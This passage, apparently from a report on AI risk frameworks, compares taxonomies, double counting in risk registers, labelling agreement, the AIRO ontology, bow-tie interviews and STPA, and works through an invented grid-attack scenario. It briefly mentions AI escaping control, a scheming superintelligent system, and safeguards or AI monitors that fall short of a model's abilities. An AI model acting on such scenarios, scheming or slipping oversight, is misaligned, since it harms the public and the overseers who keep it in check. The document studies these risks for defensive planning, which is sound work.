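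Calling something a risk can also draw attention to it, which seems to be why Hendrycks and colleagues gave competition and organisations their own headings. That doesn't explain the EU Code's list of sources, because an entry gains little attention from being one of 37, and the Code already covers security and oversight in its commitments.

Finally, official definitions of "risk" differ, and under some of them breaking the law can count as a risk to the company even if nobody outside it is harmed. The failed customer checks in the European rules for banks fit this explanation. It doesn't account for MIT's domain list, which is mixed even though Slattery and colleagues applied one definition of risk throughout.

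Ownership and testing seem to explain the most cases, including many bank headings, several labels in NIST's profile, and the categories of ForHumanity and Eticas. But this judgement comes from comparing finished lists. Authors rarely record why they chose one heading over another, and several of these reasons could apply to the same list.

### Confusing risks with harms

Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, describe a related problem. Pownall founded AIAAIC, the incident repository behind Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy, and Kanayama is a privacy lawyer who contributes to it. They argue that companies and academics regularly confuse risks with harms, and give four examples:

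- A Microsoft taxonomy classifies "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm.
- Critch and Russell include "security breaches" among harms, alongside monetary loss and damage to reputation.
- A Google DeepMind paper on language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably.
- The International AI Safety Report for the 2025 Paris summit described AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards.

The second example is only partly fair. The phrase "security breaches" does not appear in the running text of Critch and Russell's paper, which uses five yes-or-no questions to sort risks into six types, none of which is a security breach. The questions are whether one identifiable group created the AI, whether its creators expected it to have a major effect on society, whether they expected it to pose a substantial risk, whether they intended harm, and whether they were acting for a state. The phrase probably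 comes from a NIST chart of possible harms, which the paper reproduces with notes marking the large-scale ones. If so, the classification was originally NIST's, although Critch and Russell repeat it without objection.

Pownall and Kanayama define risks as negative impacts that "will occur" and harms as damage that has already occurred. Separating the two by time does not solve the problem in their first two examples. An inadequate fail-safe is a missing control whenever it occurs, and a security breach is an event. A death that may happen next year is still a harm in the scenario that leads to it. Abercrombie and colleagues allow for this by asking users of their taxonomy to mark each harm as "actual" or "potential".

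Pownall and Kanayama suggest four causes for the confusion: the lack of standard definitions, the many forms that harm can take, companies' reluctance to use the word "harm", and media hype. The lack of standard definitions supports the explanation based on official meanings. They think companies prefer the word "risk" because it makes real damage sound speculative, which complicates the explanation based on attention, but they offer no evidence about companies' motives. They also warn that the confusion could lead to misguided laws and the neglect of present harms, but do not name a law or company where this has happened.

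### How one event becomes two risks

The cost of mixing is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody tries to misuse a company's model to cause serious harm, and that the company's safeguards stop 80% of attempts. The chance of harm is 10% × 20%, or 2%. (For simplicity, assume that nobody makes more than one attempt in a year.)

A company's risk register might have one row for "misuse" and another for "inadequate safeguards". The owner of each row correctly estimates a 2% chance that it will lead to harm. If someone then adds the rows, they will report a 4% chance, although both rows describe the same event and the chance is still 2%.

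The company now improves its safeguards so that they stop 95% of attempts. The true chance of harm falls to 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, and both rows have to change.

| | Before the improvement | After, if only the safeguards row changes | After, if both rows change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Misuse" | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| "Inadequate safeguards" | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Total in the register | 4% | 2.5% | 1% |
| True chance of harm | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

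The register is least accurate in the middle column, where the total is five times the true figure. This mistake is easy to make because the person responsible for safeguards knows about the improvement, but the person responsible for misuse risks may not.

Double counting can also change which risk the company addresses first. If misuse has a 2% chance and an equally serious accident has a 3% chance, the accident should come first. Counting misuse twice would raise its total to 4% and put it ahead of the accident.

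The two rows would be harmless if they contained different quantities, such as a 10% chance of an attempt and a 20% chance that safeguards fail, and if everyone knew to multiply them. The error also occurs only if somebody adds the rows. Most published lists of AI risks have no probabilities, so the closest equivalent to adding rows is counting entries or incidents.

### Whether people sort incidents the same way

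If mixed categories are confusing, people who use them should often disagree about where an incident belongs. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which equal 1 when people always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

One small test found no such confusion. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts AI failures into classes that include both mechanisms, such as a model inventing facts, and consequences, such as legal liability. The author and an engineer from Meta separately classified 20 incidents and agreed on all of them (kappa = 1.00). Two of the incidents involved invented legal advice or citations, which fitted one class by mechanism and another by consequence, and both people classified them by consequence.

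The result shows that two experts can use a mixed list consistently, at least for 20 incidents. But their agreement does not make the totals informative, because anyone who used these labels to count how often a model invented facts would miss those two incidents.

Taxonomies that list only one kind of item have varied in how consistently people apply them. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts failures in the services that run AI models into four categories of root cause, using a written rulebook. When engineers relabelled 31 of its 156 incidents, about 90% of the labels matched and kappa was 0.89. These were technical faults, which are probably easier to classify than harms to society. CSET designed its taxonomy of AI harms partly to reduce differences in how people apply it, and the taxonomy requires "tangible" harm to involve an observable injury, loss or damage.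 Even so, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes reducing those differences as a challenge.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) presents a form for reporting attacks on AI systems, with one part for the vulnerability and a separate part for the incident and the harm. Three of the authors applied it to five incidents. The average overlap between their labels, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.71 out of 1. They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of the three had much less background than the third.

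*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children and tests agreement on how to classify 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable for the category of harm but only moderate for how the system had failed.

Written rules may help with borderline cases. Popchanovska and colleagues specify that a regulator's order counts as a legal action, while any changes the company then makes to its management count as governance. An incident with both gets both labels. Agreement between their annotators was still only 0.66 on the Jaccard index. The subcategory with the lowest kappa, 0.17, was protection against conflicts of interest, which is an arrangement inside an organisation. News reports may seldom mention such arrangements, and kappa is unreliable for rare labels, so this is weak evidence that organisational functions are especially hard to classify.

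None of these studies had people sort the same incidents with both a mixed list and an unmixed one, so they can't show how much disagreement mixing causes. Expertise and clear rules seem to matter at least as much as mixing.

### "Governance failure" in a thousand documents

MIT's mapping of AI governance documents provides better evidence of a practical problem. In the October 2025 pilot, researchers from MIT and CSET compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents. Governance failure was among the most covered risks.

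The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns against relying on the high ranking of "governance failure" because the model did not interpret the term well enough. The current page, based on about 1,000 documents, still lists governance failure among the five most covered subdomains. The Initiative says there that the model tended to count documents as covering a risk when they only contained language about governance.

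The category probably contributed to the error because it names a missing control, and text about the remedy looks much like text about the problem. "Lack of transparency", also in the top five, could cause the same difficulty, since a law can require companies to disclose information without discussing any harm from secrecy.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative doesn't attribute the error to the kind of category, and a clearer definition or a better model might remove it. It suggests that the most covered subjects may be more mature, or closer to what regulators already do. The collection consists mostly of proposals from the US government. The demonstrated harm is therefore modest, because the researchers lost the use of only one of their headline findings.

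### When a mixed list is useful

Mixed lists are easiest to defend at the start of a risk assessment, when people are trying to think of everything that might go wrong. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends using existing taxonomies and collections, such as MIT's, to prompt ideas about hazards, along with suggestions from experts and the people affected. It describes a full list of possible harms as unattainable because AI systems can cause harm in too many ways.

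Variety helps here because people notice different problems first. At the bank, a security engineer may think first of an attack, a compliance officer of a check that nobody carries out, and a customer adviser of a family that cannot get a loan. All three thoughts could lead to the same scenario, and only one person in the group needs to notice it. "Inadequate monitoring" is a good prompt if someone then asks what the bank would fail to see.

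A duplicate entry in a checklist also takes up only a few minutes of an engineer's time. Critch and Russell warn against valuing tidiness for its own sake. Sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every case without overlap, but it would be useless. They think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions, and a mixed list can do both.

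This is a good argument for varied prompts, but a weaker one for putting them all in one list. Separate lists of causes, harms and controls could contain the same prompts and would make an empty section easier to notice. A single list is quicker to explain and lets people write down an idea without classifying it first, which is probably enough to justify it for a first meeting.

The trouble starts if the group scores the entries without rewriting them. ForHumanity's template for rewriting them covers an adverse outcome, the missing or insufficient control that caused it, whoever took advantage of the gap, and the possible impact. It also allows for systems that do harm while working as expected. "Inadequate monitoring" might become "The bank refuses sound applicants from one district because nobody compares refusal rates, and families lose the chance to buy a home." The entry now describes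 something that can happen, and a colleague who had written "discriminatory decisions" could recognise the same scenario. However, the template has no place for a cause other than a missing control or an attacker, so it leaves out the biased data that led to the refusals.

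## A consistent structure for a catastrophic-risk framework

Touzet and colleagues call for a fuller description of each risk than the one in ForHumanity's template. They think a well-formed scenario names the hazard or threat that starts it, the conditions that must hold, the intermediate events, the points where barriers may succeed or fail, and the final harm. A framework for catastrophic AI risk could describe each risk this way and keep controls, functions and drivers in separate lists.

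### Eight requirements

The problems with existing lists suggest eight requirements for such a framework:

1. Each list contains one kind of entry. ORX's separate lists of causes, events and impacts are the nearest precedent.
2. Every risk takes the form "source leads to event, resulting in consequence". Nobody can write "poor governance" in this form without deciding what would actually happen.
3. Every control has a link to the step it acts on, so that a reader can see whether it works before or after the harm.
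4. A weakness in a control goes in the record of that control, as its condition: working, weak, untested or absent. It makes existing risks more likely but does not add a new one, so nobody counts "misuse" and "inadequate safeguards" separately.
5. Every organisational function has links to the controls it runs or checks, and a named owner.
6. Drivers have their own list, with links to all the risks and controls they affect. Competition between developers then appears once.
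7. Written rules settle doubtful entries.
8. People who did not write the framework test it by sorting the same entries independently.

The most important written rule would be to classify each entry by its role in a particular scenario, since a theft can be the event in one scenario and a source in another. If a control creates a new danger, as a robustness certificate can, another rule could require a separate scenario for that danger. Any entry that is still doubtful could be labelled "unclear" until someone finds out what its author meant.

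For the test, two coders could sort 100 entries that were not used in writing the rules. They should report their agreement separately for each kind, because near-perfect agreement on events could hide disagreement about drivers in a combined score. A more ambitious test would have two groups sort the same incidents, one using a mixed list and the other using separate lists. Until someone does this, the claim that separation makes sorting more consistent is a guess.

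### Chin's six pathways

Chin comes close to the second requirement by writing a hazard, an event and a consequence for each of six commonly discussed risks.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Model with the relevant capabilities | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | Model with offensive cyber capabilities | Someone carries out an attack | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains, or international conflict |
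| Sudden loss of control | AI with superintelligent capabilities | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Energy-intensive data centres | Use of carbon-intensive energy rises | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical risk | Destabilised relations between countries | "Could be triggered by any event" | International conflict and war |

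Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- Intent: whether anyone means to do harm.
- Competency: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
- Entity: whether the risk comes from people, AI or both.
- Polarity: whether one agent is involved or several.
- Linearity: whether the causes form a simple chain or feed back on each other.
- Reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or spreads to others.
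- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect of AI or a later result of one.

The dimensions and the pathways help identify different kinds of control. If a risk is intentional, checks on customers and stronger model security are likely to help, whatever the weapon. A pathway shows where a measure would act in one scenario. For a biological attack, a developer could limit the model's abilities, which would act at the start of the pathway, and health services could prepare for a pandemic, which would act at the end.

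The first three rows of the table fit the required form well. The last is the least convincing, because a destabilised world with an unspecified trigger is closer to a driver than to a scenario. Chin says the hazard and event are harder to identify in that row. The pathways are illustrations without probabilities, so they could not be used to compare risks without further work.

### AIRO and VAIR

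An ontology is a formal, machine-readable vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two that work together. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 general classes and 61 relations. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 specific classes, including 44 risk sources and 20 controls.

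In AIRO, the relation "hasRisk" connects an AI system, or one of its components, to a risk. Each risk has one or more sources, which can be hazards or threats. The risk leads to a consequence, which is its direct outcome, and the consequence leads to an impact on people, society or the environment. Another relation, "hasRiskControl", attaches a control. AIRO defines controls more broadly than ISO does, because they can act on a source, a risk, a consequence or an impact, and this almost meets the third requirement.

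One worked example is Uber's facial-recognition check on its drivers. If the system failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver lost their contract and licences. Many of the reported failures involved drivers from ethnic minorities. Using AIRO's terms, an analyst could record the failed match as the risk, the lost contract as the consequence, and the violation of the driver's rights as the impact.

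AIRO is less strict about events. Golpayegani and colleagues replaced "event" with "risk" in ISO's definition of a consequence because they consider it more accurate. But they define a risk as a state of uncertainty, which doesn't occur at a particular time as an event does. A framework for catastrophes would do better to keep events as a separate class.

AIRO also lets one entry belong to two classes. A program that checks ontologies for common faults found that some classes had not been declared disjoint, a declaration that would stop anything from belonging to both. Golpayegani and colleagues left this unchanged because some classes can share members, which is a defensible choice. The rule about roles would also let an entry belong to two classes, but would require a single class within each scenario.

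VioGén, a system used by Spanish police, also shows why a control needs a condition. It estimates how likely a victim of domestic violence is to be attacked again, and officers can raise the score if they think it is too low. According to an external audit that Golpayegani and colleagues cite, officers mostly trusted the system despite warning signs. A record that said only "officers can raise the score" would make the system look safer than it was.

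The main concepts in AIRO do not include a control's condition, a driver or an internal function such as audit, so a catastrophic-risk framework would have to add them. The two ontologies cover AI systems under the EU's AI Act and not general-purpose models, so the framework would also have to extend their scope. Still, people can build on the design. Of 63 publications that cite AIRO, 22 reused it, including IBM's software for linking risks to mitigations.

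### An attack on an electricity grid

Touzet and colleagues sketch a chain of events that could end in a widespread grid failure. A developer releases a model that writes convincing fake messages, somebody adapts it for attacks, existing defences fail to detect the attack, and the attacker compromises critical infrastructure. The tables below apply the eight requirements to a similar case. All the details and numbers are invented.

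| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A model with strong cyber abilities helps a hostile group to disable a shared electricity grid, resulting in a long blackout and many deaths |
| Risk sources | The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws; a group that wants to cause disruption; unrepaired flaws in the grid operator's systems |
| Conditions | The group can use the model, and there is a route from the operator's office network to its control systems |
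| Steps before the event | The group gains access to the model; it enters the office network; it reaches the control systems |
| Event | The operator loses control of the grid, and power fails across several countries |
| Direct consequence | 100 million people have little or no electricity for three weeks |
| Harm | Deaths from cold, unsafe water and interrupted medical care; lost income; public disorder |
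| Who is harmed | Mostly residents who have no dealings with the developer |
| Likelihood | 0.02% a year |
| Severity | Catastrophic, because of the disruption to society as well as the deaths |
| Drivers | Competition between developers, which shortens testing; international tension, which makes attacks more likely; a shortage of security staff, which delays repairs |
| Risk owner | One national energy regulator, acting for all the countries by agreement |

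The controls need their own table because they act at different points and belong to different organisations.

| Control | Step it acts on | Condition | Function that runs it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting of users | Access to the model | Working | The developer's access management | Head of product security |
| Monitoring for misuse | Use of the model to prepare the attack | Weak: reviews take two days | The developer's misuse monitoring | Head of misuse monitoring |
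| Repair of known flaws | Entry to the office network | Weak: a quarter of repairs are late | The operator's IT maintenance | Chief information officer |
| Separation of networks | Access to the control systems | Working: tested in May | The operator's security engineering | Head of security engineering |
| Manual operation | Spread and length of the blackout | Untested | Control-room operations | Director of operations |
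| Backup power in hospitals | Deaths of patients | Weak: enough fuel for four days | Hospital facilities management | Hospital chief executives |

The developer's internal audit team runs none of these controls, but the framework would link it to the first two because it checks them. If the company had no audit team, the framework would show the audit function without an owner, so nobody would need to add "lack of audit" to the list of risks.

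The likelihood comes from four figures, each of which assumes that the previous steps have already happened. There is a 10% chance each year that a group makes a serious attempt, a 20% chance that it gains effective use of a capable model, a 5% chance that it then disables part of the grid, and a 20% chance that the blackout spreads and lasts for weeks:

10% × 20% × 5% × 20% = 0.02%

Suppose the operator connects its two networks for convenience, which raises the 5% to 15%. The condition of that control changes to "weak" and the likelihood of this risk rises to 0.06%, but the register still has only one risk.

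The 20% figure for access to a model is the hardest for any one developer to estimate. A group that one company turns away may try another company's model or download one. The figure therefore has to cover every suitable model on the market, which is one reason to make a public body responsible for the whole risk.

### Moving three familiar headings

The list of risks would no longer include "governance failure", "organisational risks" or "lack of transparency". Each of these headings covers several kinds of problem, so its contents would go to several places.

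| Old heading | What someone might mean by it | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Governance failure | No law requires safety tests before release | The control "required safety tests", with the condition "absent" |
| Governance failure | A regulator may inspect developers but has no inspectors | The function "inspection", without anyone to carry it out |
| Governance failure | Governments avoid regulation for fear of falling behind | Driver |
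| Organisational risks | Staff accidentally reverse the reward used in training | Event in an accident scenario |
| Organisational risks | A company protects its model poorly against theft | The control "model security", with the condition "weak" |
| Organisational risks | A company has no chief risk officer | The function "risk monitoring", without an owner |
| Lack of transparency | Nobody can follow a model's reasoning | The condition of any control that relies on reading that reasoning |
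| Lack of transparency | A company hides its test results | The control "publication of test results", with the condition "absent" |
| Lack of transparency | Users trust a model too much because they know little about it | Risk source |

An absent control belongs in the record only if someone can name a step it would act on. This rule keeps the list of controls from including every conceivable precaution. "Publication of test results" might qualify because a grid operator that knew what a new model could do would have time to strengthen its defences.

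Moving these headings would stop a board or a minister from finding "governance" in one place. Flags, which banks use for cyber and third-party losses, would solve most of this problem. If every missing legal requirement and unfilled oversight role had a "governance" flag, a search would find them all, along with the scenarios each gap affects. That would be more useful than the original heading, provided that people apply the flags consistently.

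### How developers used bow-ties

A structure with this many fields is useful only if busy people can fill it in. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. During an interview of about an hour, each developer drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk their team had tried to reduce.

This worked well enough to produce a detailed picture of the controls. For example, 14 developers checked whether an agent had completed its task correctly, and nine restricted the data or tools it could use. So the basic format seems manageable for people who are not safety engineers, although all the developers had dealt with such risks before and worked for one company. The study can't show whether two people would draw the same risk in the same way, because the developers came from different teams and worked on different products.

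A bow-tie diagram can have something other than an event at its centre. In the interviews, developers raised concerns about attacks, but also about poor reproducibility, which is a missing system property, and unclear accountability, which is closer to a missing function. If every risk had to contain an event, they would have had to say what those last two problems could lead to. Poor reproducibility might become "an engineer cannot recreate a fault, so the agent deletes a second customer's files".

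The controls caused more difficulty than the diagrams. Seventeen of the 35 developers worried that their controls were themselves inconsistent, often because they used one AI model to check another. One described this as adding "another point of failure". If the checker only misses errors, its condition is "weak", but if it can also leak the customer data it reads, the leak is a new scenario.

Fifteen developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their job. In one case, an agent depended on a tool with a security flaw, and the team that built the tool did not consider the flaw a priority. An owner field would at least have shown whose decision it was, though it would not have given that team a reason to act.

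### Capabilities that are dangerous only in some settings

A model that finds software flaws can help a grid operator repair them or an attacker exploit them. Chin lists the ability itself as a hazard because it has both uses, but acknowledges that the line between a hazard and other risk sources is partly subjective.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make this point in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event when it might cause billions of dollars of damage, when people could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, or only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming. They also ask who should decide.

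A badly specified goal is a risk source whether it could cost a thousand dollars or a billion. The size of the loss and the context belong in separate fields, for severity and conditions respectively. Someone still has to decide which scenarios are severe enough to track, but that decision does not change the goal's classification as a risk source.

Feakins and colleagues show how easily the kinds merge. They define a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and then give "CBRN capabilities" as an example. A capability doesn't happen, although somebody's use of it does. Touzet and colleagues are clearer on this point, calling capabilities "sources of risks, not risks themselves". They cite a formula from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that makes the difference explicit:

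P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

A capability test informs only the first factor.

Khlaaf would go further and assess hazards only within a defined operating domain. An automated car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in a storm. By the same reasoning, a developer would need to assess a general-purpose model separately for each intended use, because it has too many possible uses to assess together. This is a serious difficulty for a framework meant to cover every harm, but less so for one limited to catastrophes, since far fewer uses could plausibly lead to a catastrophe.

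### Accidents as failures of control

A more fundamental challenge comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's theory that harm occurs when inadequate control allows a system to break its safety constraints. If every accident is a failure of control, it seems unreasonable to remove inadequate control from the list of risks and record it only as a condition.

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), separates different kinds of entries. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages. Analysts first identify the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map the controllers, which can be people, teams, programs or AI agents, and the commands each one gives. Next, they work out how each command could become unsafe. Finally, they write scenarios that explain why this might happen.

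*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) defines losses as outcomes in the real world and hazards as states inside the system. An unsafe control action is much more specific than "inadequate monitoring". In an example from Touzet and colleagues, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol while the human override is delayed, and a malicious person learns how to make a new pathogen. The example includes a source, an event and a potential consequence.

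However, STPA allows a weak control to be a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies eight hazards and inverts each one to produce a constraint. One constraint is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual abilities and autonomy, so the corresponding hazard must be that they fall short. Under the eight requirements, an analyst would record this shortfall as the condition of a control. The analyst would find the same gap either way, but treating it as a hazard makes it more prominent, while recording it as a condition makes it easier to avoid counting it twice.

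The stronger part of Leveson's challenge concerns accidents in which nothing is broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* points out, much as Perrow argued, that a loss can follow even when every component works properly. On the electricity grid, safety equipment might disconnect an overloaded line as intended and thereby overload the next one. Every control in the table could have the condition "working" while the blackout spread.

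To deal with this, analysts should check each control's condition and also ask what would happen if it worked as designed at the wrong moment or in combination with another control. Any harmful outcome would become a new scenario. The multiplication in the grid example has the same weakness, because its figures are reliable only if someone has considered how the parts interact. For a tightly connected system, it would be sensible to do an STPA first and use the results to write the scenarios.

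### Catastrophes without a single event

Some catastrophes could develop over decades. Chin says that no single event triggers the environmental harm from data centres, because it builds up continuously. Gradual loss of control is similar, since people could hand over work and decisions to AI systems for years without losing control on any particular day.

ISO's definition helps because it counts a change in circumstances as an event, and such a change can be slow. Chin's entry "AI displaces human labour" already describes a change of this kind. To make the entry usable, a framework would need to add a threshold and a date by which someone will check whether it has been crossed. For example, the event might be that most households in a country can no longer support themselves through work. This would be either true or false in a given year, and the steps leading to it could include falling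 wages and the loss of entry-level jobs.

Any such threshold is partly arbitrary. A country just below it would have almost the same problem as one just above it, so the record should include the trend as well as the event. Controls would also have to start well before the threshold. Chin notes that intervening at the source is difficult here because people want capable AI, and suggests managing how society adopts it and making sure people's needs are met.

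Geopolitical risk needs a different solution because its trigger could be anything, which doesn't help an analyst. "Destabilised relations between countries" should therefore go in the list of drivers, linked to more specific scenarios such as an accidental exchange between automated defences.

### Harm to people outside the company

Enterprise risk management protects a company's own objectives, but most of the victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders. A developer could fill in every field for the grid attack and still rate it as minor, because its own loss might be a lawsuit and a year of poor results. The interviews at IBM suggest that this concern is realistic, since developers there put product and business risks, such as poor performance and low adoption, ahead of wider harms such as job losses and threats to users' privacy.

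The field for who is harmed is meant to prevent this, as is AIRO's distinction between consequence and impact. But people can still fill in such a field incorrectly. For example, Chin's "reach" dimension separates harm to those involved from harm to third parties, yet Chin classes both biological attacks and human extinction as "internalized". Most people killed in a pandemic would have no connection to the model or the attacker, so "externalized" seems more accurate under Chin's own definition. A company should therefore rate severity by the harm to everyone, and record its own losses separately if it needs them.

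Deciding who may accept the remaining risk is harder. In the practice that Feakins and colleagues describe, a risk owner decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. British safety regulation uses the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an owner stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This works reasonably well in a factory with an inspector. It is much less reassuring when the owner is an executive whose company gains from the release while people outside the company bear the risk.

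Rearranging the lists cannot settle this question. Touzet and colleagues suggest one division of labour, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare those results with limits set in advance. A shared structure would make that comparison easier because different developers would at least be describing the same kind of thing.

### Risks that nobody has thought of

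The tables can include only scenarios that someone has thought of, so a neat set of them could make a framework look more complete than it is. Chin says that the six risks are not exhaustive and that each pathway is only one way the risk could develop.

With separate lists, an analyst could pair each risk source with each event to look for overlooked scenarios, much as Google DeepMind's researchers crossed their two principles. This would not reveal a source or event missing from the lists. Kaplan and Garrick's category for "other" scenarios is still the best way to acknowledge that the lists may be incomplete.

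The "other" row should have controls too. Backup power in hospitals would save patients whether the blackout came from an AI-enabled attack, a storm or something nobody had predicted. If analysts credit a control only with the scenarios they have listed, they will undervalue general precautions like this one and may cut them in favour of defences against the listed attacks.
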